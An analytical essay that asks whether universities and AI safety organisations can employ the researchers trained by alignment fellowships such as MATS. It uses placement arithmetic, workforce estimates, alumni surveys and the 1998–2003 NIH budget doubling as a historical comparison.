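# Can universities absorb the researchers trained by AI alignment fellowships?

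## Training places, permanent posts and the arithmetic of absorption

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. It is the technical core of AI safety, which also covers policy, security and testing models for dangerous abilities. Many researchers now enter the field through an alignment fellowship, a mentored research programme that usually lasts three to six months. Foundations and AI companies can expand these programmes within a year, but universities add professorships far more slowly. This raises the question of whether universities can absorb the people fellowships train, and what happens to the rest.

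*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, describes a surplus of young researchers from training programmes and a shortage of senior researchers who could guide them. Organisations with this shortage turn fellows away even though they have vacancies for senior staff.

Researchers disagree about the field's boundaries. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 conference papers and finds two camps that seldom write together. One is concerned with deceptive or very powerful systems, and the other with social bias and present harms. Both use the word "alignment" but disagree about what it means. A university that hires a professor of AI ethics may therefore not have created a post that a typical alignment fellow could fill.

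### From fellowship to professorship

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, lists programmes that are free to participants and have a cohort, a curriculum or mentors. It excludes ordinary job postings. Most of the listed programmes require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications. Because a fellowship does not confer a degree, many people who finish one are still at the most junior level by a university's standards.

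An academic research career starts with a doctorate. In the United States, the median science or engineering doctorate took 6.6 years in 2016, according to *Predicting academic career outcomes by predoctoral publication record*. The supervisor's research grant often pays the student, though departments also pay students to teach and some students bring their own awards. After the doctorate, many scientists take a postdoc, a temporary research job under a professor. Contracts commonly run for one to three years, and people often hold more than one. Ginther and Rosenbloom (2025) note in *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions* that most postdocs are also paid from a grant held by the principal investigator who runs their group. Postdocs are unevenly spread across fields, and biomedicine and health accounted for 58% of those at American universities in 2023.

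The tenure track comes next, typically about six years as an assistant professor before the university decides whether to make the post permanent. The university usually pays the salary from its own budget, through what administrators call a faculty line. One appointment can occupy a line for decades. *There are alternatives*, a proposal for reforming German universities, models a professorship that starts at age 32 and lasts 35 years.

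How quickly each type of position can grow depends on who pays for it. A new grant can create a postdoc position within months, whereas a new faculty post commits the university for decades. According to Ginther and Rosenbloom, American universities had 18,101 postdocs in 1979 and 68,500 in 2019, nearly four times as many, though better counting explains part of the rise. Full-time science and engineering faculty less than doubled, from 125,600 in 1977 to roughly 223,500 in 2017.

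### What an employer can take

Absorptive capacity is the number of new researchers that an employer, or a whole sector, can hire and supervise in a year without lowering its standard. Funding for posts and supervisors' time both limit it. A professor who can properly guide six doctoral students cannot guide twelve, even if a foundation offers to pay for them. A post also stays empty if everyone good enough for it prefers their outside option, the best other job open to them. In alignment, that may well be a job at an AI company.

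The number of doctoral students a department can take is limited by its funding, its professors' time and the number of suitable applicants who accept, whichever is lowest. Suppose a department has money for ten new students and professors with time for six, but only four of the applicants it wants accept. It will take four, even if a donor pays for ten more places or the department adds a supervisor, though a larger stipend might raise the number. Anyone estimating a university's capacity therefore needs to know all three limits, not just its budget.

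People who find no post can queue, taking another fellowship, short contract or postdoc while they keep applying. They can leave alignment research, which is attrition. Or they can move into capabilities work, research or engineering whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable. That move also takes a person out of alignment, but it is worth counting separately. A funder who pays for training to reduce the risks from AI loses the investment when a fellow goes into banking, and may also have added to those risks when a fellow helps speed up the technology.

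Somebody who leaves a university for a nonprofit group or a company's safety team is still doing alignment research. Many researchers can make such moves. For example, the number of life science PhDs working in the United States quadrupled over about fifty years without a matching rise in faculty jobs, and *From goal to outcome* reports that the private sector, especially biotechnology, absorbed much of the growth. The shortage of professorships was a loss to science only to the extent that industry could not use these researchers.

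*Market share and recent hiring trends in anthropology faculty positions* describes a case in which 500 new doctorates a year compete for 100 jobs. If nobody gives up, as many as 2,000 people are waiting after five years. If a fifth of the unsuccessful candidates give up each year, the queue levels off at 1,600, and 400 people then leave annually, which equals the yearly surplus of candidates over jobs. Greater persistence in such a market means that people wait longer before leaving, but it does not reduce the number who eventually leave.

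### The placement formula

The share of trainees who can become professors depends on three quantities. Let L be the average length of a professor's career in years, g the yearly growth of the faculty as a fraction of its size, and p the number of doctorates that each professor supervises to completion in a year. For every professor in post, retirements and other departures free about 1/L of a post each year, and growth adds g. Ghaffarzadegan and Xu (2018), in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors*, build their simulation of faculty hiring on the same sum of exits and new positions. Dividing openings by new doctorates gives

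share who can become professors = (1/L + g) / p

In an invented faculty, careers last 30 years and each professor produces 0.3 doctorates a year, or three a decade. With no growth, the share of graduates who can get a permanent post is (1/30)/0.3, or about 11%. If the faculty grows by 2% a year, the share rises to 18%. If a funder then doubles the number of doctoral places, so that each professor produces 0.6 doctorates a year, it falls to 9%. The doubling more than cancels the gain from growth, even if the faculty keeps growing by 2% a year indefinitely.

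Even 18% is somewhat high, because the formula assumes that a fixed thirtieth of the faculty leaves each year. A faculty that has grown for decades has many young members and relatively few near retirement. If everyone served exactly 30 years, the figure would be nearer 15%.

With g at zero, the formula reduces to 1/(p × L), where p × L is the number of doctorates a professor produces in a career. In a 2014 paper from MIT, Richard Larson, Navid Ghaffarzadegan and Yi Xue called this number the reproduction number of academia, or R0, after the number of people one carrier of a disease infects. In the invented faculty it is 9. Neuroskeptic's *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?* sets out their calculation for MIT, where 1,000 faculty produce about 500 doctorates a year. That is 0.5 per professor each year, or 10 over a 20-year career. For American engineering as a whole they calculated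 an R0 of 7.8, which leaves a professorship for 12.8% of graduates. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 20-year career. With careers of 30 years and the same yearly output, R0 would be 11.7 and the share 8.5%.

In *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024) repeated the exercise with data for 2006 to 2021. They found an average R0 of 8.1, which puts the share at about 12%. The share fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then changed little. In computer science, the discipline closest to alignment, it was 12 to 13% in the last years of the data. Roy and colleagues also assumed 20-year careers and a constant number of posts. If faculty numbers instead grew by 1.5% a year, roughly the long-run American rate in science and engineering, the engineering share would be about 16%.

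Figures for narrow categories are less reliable. Environmental engineering apparently had the worst odds of any branch, with an R0 of 17.3, but some universities report those departments under civil engineering, and the figure fell to 6.3 when Roy and colleagues merged the categories. Alignment would pose the same problem, since a machine learning professor can supervise alignment doctorates without holding a post in alignment. Averages also don't show who gets the jobs. About a fifth of American universities trained nearly 80% of the tenure-track faculty hired between 2011 and 2020.

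Neuroskeptic's more basic objection is that the calculation assumes every graduate wants to be a professor. Roy and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which fewer than half of graduate students wanted a long-term academic career. If half of engineering doctoral graduates want a professorship, their odds of getting one are about one in four. This correction is fair but partial, because some of the students who say they want to leave have presumably been put off by the odds. The formula is best read as a ceiling on how many can stay, and it cannot be used to estimate how many of the others are disappointed.

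A university that creates a professorship to relieve the shortage of posts places one graduate, but the new professor then trains nine more over a career. Steady growth in faculty lines keeps up the share of graduates placed while it lasts, but a single burst of hiring eventually adds more candidates than it placed.

### Delays

These quantities also change at different speeds. A foundation can double its spending in a year, and a fellowship can use the money to produce trained people a few months later. A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 and takes the median time will finish in 2034 and, with a two-year postdoc, reach the faculty market in 2036. Faculty posts turn over even more slowly. If careers last 30 years and ages are evenly spread, half of today's professors will still be in their posts in 15 years. Ending mandatory retirement at 70 for American professors in 1994 slowed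 turnover further. In the invented faculty, lengthening careers from 30 years to 35 cuts the share from 11% to 9.5%.

Employers who suddenly receive money cannot wait for new students to finish doctorates. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* recounts that when Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of biomedical research, laboratories filled temporary posts largely with people who had trained abroad. Students, meanwhile, choose a career years before they look for a job in it, and those who began doctorates in 2005 could not have foreseen the recession. In anthropology, about 98 people from each graduating year between 2004 and 2009 found American faculty posts, compared with about 61 from each year between 2010 and 2014, after the recession, though the later graduates had had less time to look.

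### How large the field is

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the closest thing to a census of the AI safety workforce. It lists organisations and estimates the full-time equivalents at each from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, though McAleese calls the final step an intuitive guess. The totals were 604 technical researchers and 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

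Sixteen of the active technical entries are university groups, including one student society. Together they have about 130 people, a little over a fifth of the technical total. If each group had one professor with a 30-year career, retirement would open one professorship about every two years. Almost all university posts in alignment will therefore have to be newly created or reassigned from other subjects.

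The total is probably too low. One reader of McAleese's analysis noted that its estimates for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. The count for AI companies looks especially low, with 85 technical researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, and another 20 people in governance at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff for Bloomberg in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports the result as about 373 people at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, and objects, with some reason, that nobody has defined what the 373 do. Using that figure instead of McAleese's would add about 270 people to the total.

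Publication counts also suggest a larger field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all accepted papers. Six hundred people could hardly have written all of those, so many authors must work at places missing from lists of safety organisations, including ordinary computer science departments. Some of the growth may be existing kinds of work relabelled as safety research. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes the broadest estimate, apparently from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, of "a few thousand people" working on the most important risks from advanced AI.

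There is no reliable headcount for 2026, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists this among the missing data. If McAleese's figures grew for another year at the rates he fitted, 21% for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work, the total would be roughly 1,400 people. If he undercounted by as much as his reader suspected, the number is between 2,000 and 3,000.

At the same growth rates, the organisations he lists add about 280 posts a year, of which about 130 are technical. Doubling the total to allow for the undercount still gives fewer than 600. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes in 2026. Departures also open some posts, and some fellows already have a job or degree course to return to. Unless those numbers are very large, fellowships are training several times as many people each year as the field can absorb.

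## Alignment fellowships: how many people they train and where those people go

The forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows for 2026 combines very different programmes. One fellow may spend three months in Berkeley doing full-time research, with free housing and meals, while another works from home for a few hours a week alongside a degree. The full-time fellow will probably need a job when the fellowship ends, but the student may not need one for years.

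MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, is the best documented of these programmes. It started in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, with about five participants, and its initials now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

### Inside MATS

A MATS fellow spends 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, normally at 40 hours a week. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, mentors meet each fellow for at least an hour a week. Research managers, who keep projects moving and help with grant applications, also see most fellows weekly. In the largest group of mentors, the programme opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some out before giving their preferences, and they start on an assigned project in the second week. They usually submit a research plan midway through, and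 they present their work at a symposium at the end.

For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month, or about $40 an hour, plus housing, meals, travel and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. MATS paid $50 an hour until 2023, when it cut the rate to $40 to support more people. It then cut the rate to $30 after 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept that. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, argues in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* that a safety programme should pay less than a technology company's internship, because the sacrifice helps select people who care about the mission.

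After the 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS grants it to more than 80% of those who apply. In January 2026, Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, that about 75% of all fellows continue. A typical fellow therefore spends 9 to 15 months in the programme.

About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. MATS used a language model to screen out clearly weak applicants, then had a model score the rest against rubrics. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. Applying is time-consuming. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025),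 one applicant reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions from particular mentors, and receiving no offer.

Rejected applicants often try again. MATS encourages this and routinely admits people who have applied several times, so some of the people waiting to enter alignment work have not yet been fellows. Other programmes are even harder to enter. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many acceptance rates below 3%, but finds that many fellowships still take fewer people than they have room for. More money for places would not fill those programmes unless they lowered their standards or found better applicants.

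MATS grew from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) to 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS's *Summer 2025*), and to 120 fellows and 100 mentors a year later. The number of fellows per mentor fell from about three to just over one. MATS probably found mentors so much faster than the field adds jobs because mentoring for an hour a week is a far smaller commitment than employing somebody.

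MATS also added an autumn cohort in 2026 and now runs three cohorts a year. If each takes 120 people, MATS alone will train 360 a year, more than the roughly 280 posts that the organisations in McAleese's census add annually. With three-quarters of fellows staying on for 6 to 12 months, 135 to 270 people would be on extensions at any one time. A census that counted them as staff would considerably overstate the number of posts in the field.

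Demand for places is growing even faster. Kidd estimated that applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70% a year, while the field grows by about 25%. If applications keep growing by 50% a year and the field by 25%, the number of MATS applicants per job in the field will double in just under four years.

### From places to people who need a job

The forecast of 2,000 to 2,500 fellows comes from an April 2026 announcement of a residency for founders, project managers and other generalists. The announcement's footnote lists 20 research programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship, AI Safety Camp and SPAR. The estimate combines public and private information about these programmes, and outsiders cannot check the private part. It extrapolates from data that end in late 2024, more than a year before the announcement.

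The forecast also counts full-time and part-time places together. SPAR is part-time and remote. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs it, expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round from 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 applications six months earlier. Two rounds of 500 would be 1,000 places a year, or 40 to 50% of the forecast. AI Safety Camp is also part-time and online, so half is a reasonable guess for the part-time share, though the April forecast may have been based on smaller SPAR rounds.

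A MATS fellow does about 480 hours of research in 12 weeks, whereas a part-time participant who works ten hours a week over the same period does 120 and will usually be less ready for a research job. But many part-time participants are students or already have jobs, so they don't immediately need a job in the field.

Kairos used an AI agent to search for participants from all its programmes who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff checked each match. They found about 80 at what Kairos considers core safety organisations. Kairos calls the count conservative, and its standard for including organisations is fairly demanding. The number is still small given that its largest programme admits more than 500 people in a round, but many of the other participants joined too recently to have found a post or are still at university.

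There are also more fellowship places than people trained, because some people do more than one fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Chris Clay's analysis of 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine programmes. Clay found that 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1% did one afterwards. The second figure is probably too low, since some of the 647 were still in the programme and had not yet had the chance to do another. Among the seven programmes with more than 30 profiles, the share who did another fellowship afterwards ranged from 6.9% for MATS to 20.2% for ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge.

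Clay thought 11.1% surprisingly high, because all nine programmes are meant to lead directly to a job. One reader replied that a second fellowship may just mean that a career change takes six months instead of three. This is plausible. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes a series of fellowships from introductory to advanced, and the low figure for MATS fits the idea that people work up to it and then stop doing fellowships. But Clay's data doesn't separate these people from fellows who wanted a job and could not get one. Pivotal, another research fellowship, lists Anthropic's fellowship alongside employers such as Google DeepMind among the places its 129 alumni have gone, although someone who moves to another fellowship has not yet taken a job.

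A rough correction is to subtract 1,000 part-time places from the forecast, which leaves 1,000 to 1,500 full-time places. If 12% of those go to people who have already done a fellowship, about 900 to 1,300 newcomers finish a full-time programme each year. With 280 to just under 600 posts added a year, there are between 1.6 and 4.6 newcomers for each new post, compared with 3.6 to 9 on the uncorrected forecast. The surplus of newcomers is therefore perhaps half as large as it is on the uncorrected forecast.

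### What the surveys found

MATS's first survey, in early to mid-2024, covered people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and MATS reports the combined figure of 78%. The 49% includes interns, so the share with lasting jobs in these fields was lower.

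About 85 alumni did not reply. If all of them had left the field, the share still doing alignment research would be 36%, and if all had stayed, 90%. Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who have left the field have less reason to fill in a MATS questionnaire than those who still hope for introductions and job leads, so the true share is probably below the 78% found among those who replied.

MATS also followed up the 36 fellows who did a four-month extension between April and July 2024. About five months after it ended, 18 of them described their situation. Six were independent researchers, four were doing doctorates, three had found no work and one was building skills in industry, outside AI safety. At most four had joined or founded a safety organisation. MATS reports that 61% were working full-time on AI safety, so it must be counting independent researchers and at least some doctoral students.

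These fellows were fairly strong candidates. They had endorsements from their mentors and research plans that outside reviewers had approved, and MATS had turned down 28% of applicants for the extension. In a survey of 16 of them near its end, almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Many aimed for a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of one who had succeeded. Respondents worried that employers were advertising for people with three to five years of engineering experience. The follow-up covered only 18 people, so each accounts for almost six percentage points, and safety teams have hired many more people since 2024. It is still the only one of the MATS studies to compare the jobs fellows wanted with the jobs they got.

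The third survey, run in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, a response rate of about 27% if MATS wrote to all of its roughly 450 alumni. The published analysis covers 106 people, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

Its employment figures are unusable. The summary says 50 to 80% or more of respondents work at a safety organisation, but the table by cohort shows 83 to 100%. The same table also places at least half of every cohort at a frontier AI company. In one group of 18, 94% are listed as working at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier company. The summary also ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above new skills as benefits of MATS, but the table ranks skills first. Something evidently went wrong in the coding. Nearly a third of the 106 respondents also came from the summer 2025 cohort, whose main programme ended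 that August. They would have had little time to find an employer, so some may have named their mentor's organisation.

### Independent research on grants

Between 29% and 33% of alumni do independent research, and whether that is a success depends on why they do it. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants from funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which often last six months. Their work may be excellent. Some prefer working this way, including one respondent in 2024 who had about ten projects to pursue alone, and a few have turned their independent work into organisations.

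Most independent researchers, though, seem to be waiting for a permanent job. Almost everyone in the extension cohort had wanted to work at an organisation, but six of the 18 ended up independent. MATS says several of them continued their research while looking for permanent positions. In the 2024 survey, one person had been applying for safety jobs "for years now" and found short grants too stressful, and another called the life gruelling and lonely. Kidd concedes that new researchers should not have to compete for grants so early, and writes that some should have unconditional funding for a year or two.

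A postdoc comes with a salary, a supervisor and colleagues. Independent researchers have to find all three themselves, and they compete with the next cohort of fellows each time they apply for a grant. They should be counted as still in the queue for a position, rather than as placed or as attrition, because they are doing alignment research but no employer has hired them. The exception is those who say they prefer to work alone.

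### Who goes to a university

Four of the 18 people in the extension follow-up, or 22%, were doing doctorates. MATS records no other moves into academia in that group, so none had a university job. Some of the four had returned to doctorates they had already begun, so the share who newly entered a university after the fellowship is below 22%. The sample is too small to estimate how far below.

University employment is documented only in scattered cases. One respondent to the 2024 survey had a postdoc on topics other than alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. MATS reports that alumni have joined groups at Berkeley, New York University, MIT and the Canadian institute Mila, but doesn't give numbers or job titles. Pivotal reports doctorates at Oxford and Stanford but doesn't say how many.

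Few fellows are eligible for an academic research job. About 15% of those at MATS have a doctorate, Kidd said in the interview, and 20% have not finished a bachelor's degree. At 360 fellows a year, roughly 54 could apply for a postdoc or a professorship straight away. The other 300 or so would first need to complete a doctorate.

Some fellows start a doctorate and then move to an AI company. Johannes Treutlein took part in MATS in summer 2022, began a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A respondent to the 2024 survey was about to pause a doctorate to join the same company. Others enter a fellowship after finishing a doctorate. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who was ready for a postdoc by academic standards, with a doctorate in alignment from King's College London. ERA was that person's third short programme, after MATS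 and one other fellowship.

### Do 80% stay in AI safety?

The most widely repeated outcome figure is that 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. In 2025, MATS applied this figure to people who had graduated before that year, but its announcement for summer 2026 gave "about 80%" for alumni in general. In August 2026, MATS replaced it with the newest figure, 75% of those who had graduated before 2026.

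The fall may have happened because earlier graduates began to leave the field, or because people who finished in 2025 found it harder to get work. Kidd counted 446 fellows by January 2026, 98 of them in the summer 2025 cohort. If the other 2025 cohort was of similar size, and 80% of the earlier graduates were still in the field, only about 69% of the 2025 graduates were working in AI safety by August 2026.

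Even that may be too favourable. A fellow from summer 2025 who took a 12-month extension would still have been on a MATS stipend in August 2026. MATS does not define "working in AI safety/security" in the announcement, so it is unclear whether it counts such people. If it does, its figure includes people MATS itself was still paying.

Non-response is probably less of a problem for the headline figure than for the surveys. By early 2025 Kidd had written that the survey data were incomplete and that staff were looking up each alumnus separately, mostly from public information. The headline figure likely comes from a similar search, so it would depend on how staff classify what they find. In the interview Kidd first said that 80% had "permanent jobs in AI safety", then explained that some of them were independent researchers on grants. The category also includes security work and safety teams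 at AI companies, where some alumni told MATS that they did capabilities work too.

The best estimate of MATS's placement rate, counting only fellows whom somebody else has hired, is a little under half. MATS said in its 2025 announcement that it had placed more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND and other organisations. That is about 45% of the 450 or so it had trained, although the wording could also mean 200 of the pre-2025 graduates alone, which would be a much larger share. The 2024 survey is consistent with the estimate of just under half. It found that 37% of the people doing alignment work were independent, and if the same proportion of the current 75% are independent, 47% of alumni work at an organisation.

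Other programmes probably do worse than MATS, which is among the most selective and best known of the fellowships. Clay's profiles also suggested that about 80% of fellows stayed in AI safety, but Clay used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted and described the result as directional. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is sceptical of that figure and expects lower retention after programmes that are short, remote or open to people less interested in the mission.

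### What fellows would have done otherwise

A placement rate is weak evidence of what a fellowship achieved if its fellows would have found the same jobs without it. MATS chooses applicants with research experience and pays them less than they could earn elsewhere. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend. People this committed would often have found another way into the field.

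In a MATS survey of alumni, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress in applying for jobs. Alumni who liked the programme may have been more likely to reply, and those who would not have published a paper without MATS might still have had the same career. A few answers were less favourable. One respondent said they would have gained more as an engineer by staying in their previous job, and another was unsure whether moving into technical research had been a good thing.

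Kidd suggests that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to Berkeley or London and hope that a mentor answered their emails. When MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, many of those it rejected were already proficient researchers or engineers who could find no better option. If so, the programme gives fellows mentors and contacts they would have struggled to find alone. It would also mean that someone equally capable would often have taken a fellow's place, so admitting any one fellow makes less difference than the fellow's own account suggests.

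The natural comparison is between fellows and applicants who nearly got in. For summer 2026, MATS has applicants' scores, a cut-off near 600th place, and ranked lists from mentors that separate the last offers from the waiting list. Following both groups for two years would show how much a fellowship changes the chance of getting a job in alignment. Kidd has said that an independent team would be preferable to MATS for this kind of analysis, and MATS would only have to share the data.

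Any such study would need to treat founders separately, because they create jobs for other people rather than filling existing ones. MATS reports that 10% of alumni have co-founded safety start-ups that are still active, and one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would not exist without the programme. A few successful founders could affect the balance between fellows and jobs more than a change of several percentage points in everyone else's placement rate.

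## The doubling of the NIH budget, 1998 to 2003

Alignment fellowships are too new to show what happens to trainees when a field's funding stops growing, but American biomedical research has already been through this. Between 1998 and 2003 Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then kept it almost level for a decade. About 83% of the money goes to researchers outside the agency. Johnson (2013), in *Brief History of NIH Funding*, puts their number at more than 300,000, at 2,500 universities, hospitals and other institutions.

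Hardly anyone in Washington opposed the doubling. In 1997 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to endorse doubling the budget in five years, according to Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2012) in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, instead write that a coalition in Congress wanted to take ten years and the Clinton administration chose five. Republicans later celebrated the result in a budget chart headed *GOP Delivers on Promise*.

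A prominent warning came in 1998, when a National Research Council committee found that universities were already producing more life science PhDs than there were jobs in which they could use their training independently, and urged restraint. According to an MIT thesis by Gomez Diaz (2012), some scientists attacked this advice and others ignored it.

### Five years of growth, then a freeze

The NIH budget rose from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, growing by 14% to 16% every year. Growth fell to 3% in 2004, and the regular budget never grew by more than 3.2% in any year through 2013. In 2006 it shrank by 0.1%, the first cut since 1970. The cost of doing biomedical research usually rose faster than the budget, which by 2013 could buy 22% less than in 2003. Congress added a one-off $10.4 billion in 2009 as part of its response to the recession, and NIH had two years to commit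 it.

NIH's appropriations history gives a total budget of $13.7 billion for 1998. Research grants grew from $9.8 billion that year to $19.6 billion in 2004, a year after the doubling ended, according to an appendix to Freeman and Van Reenen. In the 2025 draft of their paper on postdocs, Ginther and Rosenbloom say that the doubling took funding from $9.8 billion to $19.6 billion, but those figures evidently cover only grants and run to 2004.

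On Johnson's figures, about four-fifths of the real gain remained in 2007, and nearly half in 2013. The freeze was therefore milder than some accounts suggest. Freeman and Van Reenen, for example, wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a 2008 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the fall in real spending had largely undone the increase.

Universities suffered because they had planned for more growth. Many had built laboratories with their own money and hired staff to fill them, expecting future grants to cover the cost. Elias Zerhouni, then NIH's director, said that even in the worst scenario people had not expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

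### From grants to doctorates

NIH divided the extra grant money about equally between more grants and larger ones. Between 1998 and 2003, the number of research grants rose by 37%, and the average grant grew by 38% before adjusting for inflation, from about $291,000 a year to $401,000. Most of the extra money went to professors who already had laboratories. The number of senior life science faculty grew by 13% over the same period.

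A professor with a larger grant needs more people in the laboratory, and a postdoc can start work at once. But the number of life science doctorates from American universities held steady at about 8,500 a year, so many of the new postdocs came from other countries. About half of the foreign-born postdocs had trained outside the United States.

The same grants paid for doctoral students. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) reports that admissions to biomedical programmes rose by 23% in five years. A biomedical doctorate took about seven and a half years in 1998, so these students began to graduate around 2005, two years after the budget stopped growing. The number of life science doctorates started to climb then, and by 2012 it had reached about 12,000 a year, 41% more than in 1998.

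Admissions during the doubling explain only part of that rise. Most people who graduated in 2012 would have begun their doctorates in 2004 or 2005, when NIH's budget was already failing to keep up with inflation. Professors still had multi-year grants to spend, and students kept enrolling.

Postdoc counts in Garrison (2015) show the delay. Foreign postdocs had outnumbered American ones in the biomedical sciences since 1999, but between 2003 and 2009 the number of American postdocs rose by 4,447 and the number of foreign postdocs by only 1,436. Laboratories had first hired from abroad, and American graduates arrived later, when there was much less new money to employ them.

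The share of new life science doctorates with no definite employment at graduation rose from 27.6% in 1998 to 37% in 2012. Because there were also more graduates, the number without a job nearly doubled, from about 2,300 to 4,400. Among those who did have a definite job, the share going into a postdoc rose from 60.9% in 1998 to a peak of 70% in 2010. If that share was still close to 70% in 2012, about 2,300 graduates that year had a definite job other than a postdoc, compared with 2,400 in 1998, even though universities were producing 3,500 more doctorates a year.

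The recession that began in late 2007 must account for some of this. It made jobs scarcer, led older professors to put off retirement and probably sent more people to graduate school. No one has cleanly separated its effect from that of the doubling.

The number of postdocs also grew less than one widely available figure suggests. In a draft paper, Ginther and Rosenbloom write in one place that the number of biomedical postdocs increased by 134% between 2000 and 2010, and in another that the number of biomedical and health postdocs has increased by only about 30% since 2000, nearly all of it in the first decade. The lower figure is right. Garrison's counts imply growth of 19% between 2003 and 2009, and Freeman and Van Reenen report 18% for the biological sciences during the doubling. The Population Reference Bureau (2014) found growth of less than 20% in each of three periods of NIH funding,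 and even the combined total is only 58%. The draft plots postdoc numbers on a scale where the year 2000 equals 100, so 134 is probably the value for 2010, which would mean an increase of 34%.

### Why grants became harder to win

The success rate of applications for NIH research project grants fell from 31% in 1998 to 18% in 2011. Almost all of the fall came after the doubling, since the rate was still about 30% in 2003, although Gomez Diaz and colleagues date the start of the decline to shortly after 1998.

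Freeman and Van Reenen's appendix shows what happened to the R01, the standard NIH grant for an individual scientist's project. Winning one usually allows a researcher to run a laboratory. The figures below combine first-time applicants with previously funded ones and include a few equivalent types of grant.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget, in 2003 dollars | $16.2 billion | $27.1 billion | $25.2 billion |
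| People applying | 17,139 | 20,027 | 22,946 |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 30.9% | 30.2% | 20.7% |

After inflation, NIH had 56% more to spend in 2006 than in 1998, but it made slightly fewer of these awards, while applications for them had risen by 43%. From the peak in 2003 to 2006, the cut in awards lowered the success rate slightly more than the growth in applications did.

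NIH cut awards mainly because it had already promised much of its budget to existing grants. An R01 typically runs for four years, and NIH pays it in yearly instalments. For example, an agency that supports 100 four-year grants of equal size on a level budget can replace the 25 that end each year. If its budget grows by 15% a year for five years, it can make 40 new awards in the first year and 66 in the fifth. Once the budget stops growing, the agency can fund new grants only with money from those that end, so the next year's awards fall by 36%, to 42, even though total spending stays the same.

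NIH's grants vary in length, so the real drop was more gradual. Grants had also grown larger, so each award used more of the budget, and NIH had put a good deal of the new money into other kinds of project grant. It later tried to free money for new grants by cutting payments on existing ones, by 2.35% in 2006, and new awards recovered a little in 2007.

Meanwhile, the number of people applying for R01s rose by 34% between 1998 and 2006, and each submitted about 7% more applications a year. Some were new faculty whom universities had hired expecting them to win grants. Others had begun to apply more often. A scientist who used to renew one grant every four years, but now fails and reapplies each year, counts as an applicant four times as often.

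Researchers also spent more time on failed applications. The share of new proposals funded on first submission fell from 17% in 2003 to 8% in 2006. Robert Siliciano, an infectious disease specialist at Johns Hopkins, told a Senate panel in 2007 that he spent about 60% of his time preparing applications, up from about 30%.

R01 success rates fell by about a third both for first-time applicants and for people with earlier grants. First-time applicants' share of the awards barely changed, from 24% in 1998 to 23% in 2006.

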